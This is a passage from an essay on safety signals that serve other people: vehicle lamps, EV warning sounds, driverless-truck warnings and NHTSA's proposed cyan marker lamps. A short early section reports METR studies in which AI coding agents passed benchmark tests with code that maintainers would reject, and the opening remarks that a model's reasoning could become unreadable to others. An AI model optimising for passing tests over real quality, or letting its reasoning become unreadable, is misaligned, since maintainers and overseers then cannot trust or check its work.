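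Like a headlight's beam, a model's text can have two uses, and training protects only the use that affects the reward. But the beam is the same light for the driver and the cyclist, so as long as the driver needs it, the cyclist benefits too. Text can stay useful to the model that writes it while becoming useless to everyone else. Lidar is a closer comparison, because its pulses are also light, but they guide the car without being visible to the cyclist.

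A model that could solve the problem without writing anything down would be like a laser-guided car, which can find its way with its lamps off even though other people need them to see it. The model's written reasoning would help only its readers, and would last only if something other than solving the problem rewarded it.

### Code for the next person

Computer code is also used in two ways. Machines run it, and people have to understand it before they can safely change it. Comments and documentation are there only for readers and don't affect how the code runs. Automatic tests, the most common way to score AI coding agents, check only whether the code works.

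METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automated test scores with human judgement in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' developers, but no attempt was good enough to add to the project without changes. Even the attempts that passed included too few tests of their own, and they often lacked documentation or departed from the project's style. METR estimated that an experienced developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a passing attempt.

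METR (2026) followed this with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which maintainers of several open-source projects reviewed code that AI agents had written for a standard benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, partly because of unclear code but also because some solutions had faults that the tests had missed. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. The experiment is still good evidence that agents can score well on tests while neglecting the people who have to maintain the code.

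Unlike a pedestrian, a maintainer can see that documentation is missing before accepting the code, and can send it back. If developers reject unreadable code often enough, companies have a commercial reason to train their agents to write more readable code. That reason is weaker when nobody reads the code before it goes into use, or when the person who struggles with it five years later works for a different firm.

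The agent that wrote the code may also benefit from its own comments. Many coding agents start each session with no memory of the last, so a note about why a function works as it does can save the agent from working it out again. This is an own-vision benefit, like the light a headlamp gives its driver, and for now it favours good documentation. It would shrink if agents kept better private records or could understand uncommented code at a glance, but a human newcomer to the project would need the comments as much as before.

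## Rules and built-in defaults: what regulators keep when the driver is gone

Governments decide on pedestrians' behalf which lamps and sounds a car must have before anyone may sell it, because pedestrians can't reject a car the way a maintainer can reject code that lacks comments. These rules are evidence of what it takes to keep a signal in use when the sender gains little from it. They differ mostly in how much they leave to the driver, and that difference matters much more when a car has no driver.

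### What the lamp rules leave to the driver

In the European Union, new types of car and small van have needed daytime running lights (DRL) since February 2011, and new types of lorry and bus since August 2012. The lamps must come on automatically. Under UN Regulation No 48, they may stay off while the parking brake is on or an automatic gearbox is in park. A driver may also switch them off at up to 10 kilometres an hour, but they must come back on above that speed or once the car has gone 100 metres, so the driver cannot keep them off in ordinary traffic.

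This succeeded in Germany where advice had not, though slowly, because a rule for new models spreads only as people scrap their old cars.

The US federal lighting standard, FMVSS No. 108, permits daytime running lights and limits their brightness but doesn't require manufacturers to fit them. In the late 1990s General Motors fitted them and Ford often didn't, and buyers mostly took whatever came with the car.

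Canada has required automatic daytime running lights since the end of 1989, but some drivers saw a bright dashboard at dusk and assumed that their tail lamps were on. Under a 2018 amendment, new vehicles from September 2021 must either turn on the tail lamps whenever the daytime running lights are on, turn on all the lamps automatically in poor light, or keep the dashboard dark in poor light until the driver turns on the lamps. UN Regulation No 48 offers manufacturers a very similar choice.

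| Rules | DRL on new cars | How DRL come on | What lights the tail lamps at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Required | Automatically | The car, or a driver whom the car reminds |
| Canada | Required | Automatically | The car, or a driver whom the dark dashboard reminds |
| United States | Optional | As the manufacturer chooses | The driver, unless the manufacturer has automated it |

The dark dashboard is an elegant fix for a human driver because it restores the old link between a readable speedometer and lit tail lamps. But it works only if somebody is looking at the dashboard. With an automated driving system (ADS) driving, only the other two options would still light the tail lamps.

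### The switch and the lamp

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Many of those standards assume that a person is driving. Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Asks for Comments on Automated Driving Rule* reproduces the agency's examples of where this assumption causes problems. For the lighting standard, these are the controls for the hazard warning lights, the turn signals, and switching between upper and lower beams. The standard requires each control to be manual, and its compliance tests have a person operate it. The lamps themselves pose no difficulty, since a driverless car can carry them as easily as any other car.

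General Motors made the same distinction in 2022, when it asked NHTSA for a temporary exemption for the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It asked to leave out the manual switches required by the lighting standard but planned to keep the lamps. The exemption would have covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year, the legal limit. San Francisco's transport agencies objected to how Cruise's existing cars drove, because they sometimes stopped in traffic lanes and blocked other people. The agencies wanted any expansion to come in small steps. General Motors shelved the Origin in 2024 and withdrew the petition before NHTSA had ruled on it.

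Exemptions are still available, and NHTSA has asked for comments on interim guidance for companies that want one for commercial use. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, as compliant instead of seeking an exemption, and put it into service in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), the agency particularly wants to know whether Tesla concluded that some safety requirements don't apply to such a car. Self-certification lets a manufacturer decide which requirements still have a purpose before any official looks at the car.

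NHTSA is rewriting the standards one at a time. Its March 2026 proposal on wipers and defrosters would apply to vehicles built from 180 days after a final rule, and NHTSA notes that manufacturers could still fit the equipment. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* (2026) summarises another proposal from that month, which would drop the gear-position display in vehicles without manual controls. In June the agency proposed to let manufacturers leave out the brake pedal.

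All of this equipment helps a person drive, so the proposals are easy to defend. Lighting is harder because other people use it too. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, points out that the lighting standard is also much longer and more complex than the ones NHTSA tackled first.

Regulators face some pressure to cut further. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), from the law firm Covington, describes nearly forty comments to NHTSA about outdated provisions, including lighting requirements that arguably no longer serve a safety purpose because technology has changed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, has suggested regulations to repeal or revise under a docket called "Vestigial Regulations". Some of these requirements are surely obsolete, but there is a risk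 in judging them only by whether the driver still needs the equipment. That test would correctly identify a gear display as unnecessary, but it would also wrongly rule out tail lamps, which other road users still need.

Mirrors and rear-view screens, which NHTSA also plans to reconsider, fall somewhere in between. Only the driver looks at the screen, but Congress asked for the rule requiring it because drivers were reversing over small children. A car without a driver doesn't need the screen, but it still needs a way to detect a child behind it, and a rule that only removes the screen requirement doesn't ensure that it has one.

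### What NHTSA proposed in October

NHTSA announced its proposal for the lighting standard on 23 October 2026 and published it three days later as document 2026-21794. *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that certain requirements for turn-signal, hazard and beam controls would apply only to vehicles with manual driving controls. Potter adds that manufacturers could test integrated headlamps at voltages suited to LEDs instead of the 12.8 volts the current rule requires. Neither account mentions any proposal to let a driverless car do without headlamps, tail lamps or turn signals. On this evidence, NHTSA would drop some requirements for the controls in driverless cars but still require the lamps, as General Motors suggested four years earlier.

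The wiper argument has some force for only one lamp, the upper beam. It lights an empty road far ahead for the person driving, and a car that steers by lidar gets little from it. Other people also get little from it, since the lower beam already shows them that a car is coming and the upper beam dazzles them. A regulator could reasonably let a car that steers by lidar go without it. But a robotaxi that relies on cameras may need that light as much as a person does, so an exception would have to depend on the car's sensors, not on whether it has a steering wheel.

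Under the present standard, each of these lamps has a control within reach of someone who has a duty to use it. If the controls are removed, a driverless car must still carry turn signals, but nothing in the equipment standard ensures that its software will operate them. That depends on state traffic law and on the programmers. People other than the driver might also need the hazard switch. If a robotaxi stalls in a dark street, a police officer or tow-truck driver can't turn on the flashers unless the designers have provided a way to do it.

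The proposal would also let manufacturers add a new signal, cyan (blue-green) marker lamps that show an ADS is driving, with one lamp or a pair facing in each of the four directions. The lamps would have to shine steadily, switch on and off together and sit at least 15 inches above the ground. The specifications draw on SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), a recommended practice that the standards body first issued in 2019. Mercedes-Benz tried turquoise marker lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Trucks could carry the marker lamps too, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

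Press accounts disagree about when the lamps would be lit. O'Neill (2026), in *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*, writes that they must be on whenever the vehicle is operating. EconoTimes and Potter both report that they may be lit only while the ADS is driving and nobody in the car has to watch the road, and must go off as soon as somebody does. This narrower version is more likely to be right, because it is more specific and two outlets give it independently. It also fits the lamps' purpose better. The two versions are nearly equivalent for a robotaxi with no controls, but a person drives a car like the Mercedes for part of the trip, and everyone nearby would be misled if the lamps stayed on then.

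Comments closed on 25 November 2026. Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) notes that turning such a proposal into a final rule often takes several months or more.

### Does it help to know that nobody is driving?

NHTSA expects the cyan lamps to help police and other road users tell driverless cars from ordinary ones. This would be useful to police officers, such as the one in San Francisco who walked up to an empty Cruise car in 2022. The benefit to everyone else is less clear. NHTSA has not quantified it, and says it is not requiring the lamps because it doesn't have enough information.

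People who recognise a driverless car may take advantage of it. The car nearly always gives way, so they can cut in front of it with little fear of being hit. For this reason, Volvo decided in 2016 to leave its self-driving test cars in London unmarked. Erik Coelingh, a Volvo engineer, expected that drivers would otherwise challenge the cars by braking hard in front of them.

An experiment by Soni and colleagues (2022) gives this worry some support. Eighteen people drove on a test track and interacted with a car they believed was either automated or human-driven. They accepted smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car and pulled in closer ahead of it after overtaking. Hearing good reports of the automated car's behaviour led them to drive closer to it. Soni and colleagues see a potential for drivers to exploit automated cars.

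Pedestrians may not react much to a missing driver. In a 2016 field study at Stanford University, Rothenbücher and colleagues hid the driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat and watched how pedestrians and cyclists responded. Most crossed much as they would have in front of any other car, and they hesitated mainly when it drove badly. But this was years before robotaxis became familiar, and people seeing their first driverless car have not yet learned how far they can take advantage of it.

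A smaller gap can be harmless. If the automated car brakes reliably, a driver who takes the smaller gap saves a few seconds and the car's passengers lose a few. The gap becomes dangerous when the driver is wrong about the car, or when the car has to brake so hard that someone hits it from behind. Knowing that a car is automated could also make people safer. Many early collisions with automated cars happened because the driver behind didn't expect the car to stop, and a lamp that prompted that driver to hang back might prevent some such collisions.

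In the lamp model, the cyan lamp is unusual because its own-safety benefit can be negative. Being noticed almost always protects a car, but being identified as automated may not. If other drivers exploit the lamp, a company could refuse to fit it even though it draws next to no power. Companies whose cars are already easy to recognise have less to lose from the lamp than those whose cars look like any other. Waymo's robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors on the roof, and in the summer of 2023 activists in San Francisco easily picked out driverless cars to disable by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

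Making the lamps optional weakens them as a signal. Suppose one car in ten on a street is driving itself and half of those cars show cyan lamps. Of every hundred cars, 95 show no lamp, and five of those 95 are driving themselves. A pedestrian who sees no lamp learns little, because the chance that the car is driving itself has only fallen from one in ten to one in nineteen.

A robotaxi company could easily get better evidence by fitting the lamps to a random half of its cars and comparing how often other drivers run into each group. Stationary automated cars have been hit about 11 times per million miles. If the lamps cut that by a fifth, each group would have to drive roughly 16 million miles to distinguish the effect from chance by the usual standard. Waymo alone had driven more than that in total by early 2025. Without such a trial, comparisons of cars with and without the optional lamps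 will be muddled in the same way as those for DRL, because the companies that choose the lamps will differ in other ways from those that don't.

### Warning triangles with nobody to place them

A circuit can switch on a headlamp, but American truck drivers also have a duty to other people that requires walking. When a truck stops on the road or its shoulder, the driver must turn on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, put out reflective triangles or flares. On a divided highway, the three triangles go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If a bend or hilltop hides the truck, the driver must place one of them further back, up to 500 feet away.

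Aurora, a company that develops driverless trucks, and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) in 2023 to accept flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024 because the companies had not shown that the beacons would be as safe, and the exemption would have covered a whole class of operators with little monitoring. Aurora went to court. In October 2025, FMCSA gave it a three-month waiver.

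Aurora then applied for a longer exemption of five years, which PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds* (2026) summarises. FMCSA took comments on the request until 15 May 2026. Driverless trucks would use flashing amber beacons in place of three triangles or at least six flares. Other companies could do the same after notifying FMCSA in writing, so the new request is about as broad as the one the agency had turned down.

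The beacons come on at once, whereas a human driver has ten minutes to put out warning triangles. With beacons, nobody has to walk along a motorway in the dark. On a straight road, drivers can probably see a flashing lamp from further away than a reflective triangle, which shines only in their own headlamps.

The advantage of triangles is that they can be placed well behind the truck. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers 200 feet in about two seconds and 500 feet in about five. If a truck has stopped just past the top of a hill, a triangle 500 feet back gives approaching drivers about five seconds of warning that no lamp on the truck can give, however bright it is. A triangle also works when the truck has lost electrical power, which is one reason trucks stop. The beacons are on the cab, so a long trailer blocks them from traffic behind unless the designers mount them where they can be seen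 past it.

A fair comparison would therefore depend on where trucks break down. An exemption could require a driverless truck that can still roll to avoid stopping beyond a bend or hilltop, which would preserve most of what the triangles achieve there. FMCSA can write such a driving rule, but the old rule relied on a person who could look at the road and decide where a warning would do most good, and a lamp doesn't replace that judgement.

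### Putting the noise back

Electric cars lost engine noise, a signal that no rule had ever required. At the end of 2010, Congress passed a law that required NHTSA to restore it. Under the resulting standard, which manufacturers have had to meet in full since March 2021, electric and hybrid cars must make a sound at up to 30 kilometres an hour, roughly where tyre noise takes over. European rules have required a sound on new models since July 2019 and on all new cars since July 2021, but only up to 20 kilometres an hour.

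The two also differ over stationary cars. In the United States, a car that is switched on and in gear has to make a sound even while it waits, whereas in Europe it may stay silent until it moves. The American rule is better for a blind person at the kerb, who wants to know a car is there before it pulls away, but worse for people who live near traffic lights.

Regulators soon had to decide whether drivers could turn the sound off. The original UN regulation allowed a pause switch, but a later version prohibited it. American law prohibited such a switch from the start. The theory would also support a ban, because the sound annoys drivers but warns only other people, so a driver with a switch has a reason to turn the sound off and little reason to turn it back on.

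Rules about sound also need rewording for cars without drivers. NHTSA included the sound and lighting standards among twelve that researchers examined for obstacles to certifying vehicles without manual controls. For example, the American sound requirement for stationary cars refers to the position of the gear selector, which such a car may not have. The wording is easy to fix, as long as whoever fixes it remembers that the sound is there for people outside the car.

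### Require or permit

The best argument for leaving signals to manufacturers is that official rules can stay wrong for years. Manufacturers were already selling cars with adaptive headlamps, which shape the beam around other vehicles, in Europe and Japan when Toyota asked NHTSA to allow them in 2013. The American standard was written without such lamps in mind and in effect prohibited them. NHTSA changed the rule in 2022, saying that these lamps provide more light without dazzling other drivers. For nine years, a detailed rule meant to protect third parties from glare had kept out a lamp that would have produced less of it. State laws that accidentally banned daytime running lamps did similar damage. If NHTSA required cyan lamps today and another design turned out to work better, the country might be stuck with cyan for a long time.

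Mandates can also waste money. A law requiring dedicated DRL probably pays for itself, but one requiring ordinary low beams by day may not.

Without regulation, however, manufacturers have supplied these signals unevenly. Nissan gave its first Leaf a warning sound in 2010, long before it was required to. Tesla sold silent cars until 2019, when the American rule was about to apply. Carmakers who left the sound out were giving their customers what they wanted, because buyers enjoy the quiet and the pedestrians who would have preferred some noise have no part in the purchase.

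Uniformity is a separate argument. In its proposal on cyan lamps, reported by Claims Journal, NHTSA says that a patchwork of different lights could confuse or distract other drivers. Uniformity doesn't require a mandate, because NHTSA can fix a lamp's colour and position and still leave manufacturers free to omit it. O'Neill calls this an "if equipped" standard, and the United States already uses one for daytime running lamps. People then know what the lamp means when they see it, but not what its absence means.

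The case for a mandate is strongest when a signal does almost nothing for the sender and a lot for other people. By that measure, electric car sounds need a mandate. Dedicated daytime running lights have less need of one, because they also protect the car that has them, and many American cars have them without any law. We can't yet judge whether the cyan lamp needs a mandate, because nobody knows whether it helps other people. NHTSA's decision to permit it looks right for now, but the agency's position would be stronger if it also asked companies that use the lamps to report what happens.

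Like an electric car's sound, the headlamps and rear lamps on a driverless car are signals that only other people need, and this becomes truer as the cars get better at avoiding crashes. Fortunately, the existing standard requires these lamps outright. Carmakers don't want to leave them off today, so keeping the requirement costs almost nothing. Reinstating it after a decade of cars designed without visible headlamps would cost much more.

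### What an equipment rule cannot reach

NHTSA enforces its lamp standard in detail. The standard specifies, angle by angle, how a headlamp's lower beam must distribute its light. About 19,900 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars did not meet those requirements, and in July NHTSA (2026) refused to treat the fault as inconsequential. But a car whose headlamps meet the standard still complies when it drives at night with them off, because the federal standards govern how manufacturers build a vehicle and leave its use to the states.

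State laws on when to use lights were written for human drivers. California requires lights during darkness, which it defines partly by the clock and partly by whether a person or vehicle can be clearly seen at 1,000 feet. A human driver applies the visibility test by looking. A car that steers by laser has to work out how well a human could see, and a light sensor can estimate this only roughly in fog or heavy rain.

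Enforcement had a similar gap because police could stop a driverless car but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. This gives the company a reason to care about its cars' lamps even without a crash, but only if an officer sees the car.

The rules on repair are weaker still. Federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling required safety equipment, but it doesn't require an owner to replace a dead lamp. Periodic inspections are meant to catch such faults, and the European Union requires most cars to have one after four years and then at least every two years. Much of the American robotaxi business operates in California, Arizona and Texas. California and Arizona don't inspect ordinary cars for safety, and Texas stopped doing so for most vehicles in 2025.

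If a bulb lasts five years on average, as in the invented example, a check every two years would leave the lamp dark about 17% of the time. A company that checked every car at its depot each night would cut that to about 0.03%. A well-run fleet can therefore do far better than any inspection law or private owner, but only if someone has put the tail lamps on the checklist, and the people who would notice the omission are all outside the company.

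The lighting standard contains one built-in check. Most cars must alert the driver when a turn signal fails, usually by making the dashboard indicator blink faster. A driverless car has nobody to see that warning, so if regulators drop the indicator together with the manual switch, they should require the car either to report the failure to its operator or not to start its next trip.

Signals that nobody has listed are the hardest to protect by rule, as the history of engine noise shows. Toyota began selling the Prius in the United States in 2000, Congress acted on the missing engine noise a decade later, and a replacement sound became fully compulsory in 2021. Engine noise had an organised group of people who depended on it and could explain what they had lost, but other signals have no such group. Cyclists riding past a row of parked cars look for a head in the driver's seat, because a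 car with someone in it may pull out or open a door. An empty robotaxi about to leave the kerb looks just like an empty parked car. No standard has ever required cars to show whether they are about to move off, because the driver's head already showed this.

A turn signal would cover part of that case, if the software used it before pulling out. For the rest, only general duties of care apply. A court can find a company negligent for leaving out a precaution that no regulation mentions, but only after someone has been hurt and has worked out that a missing signal was the cause.
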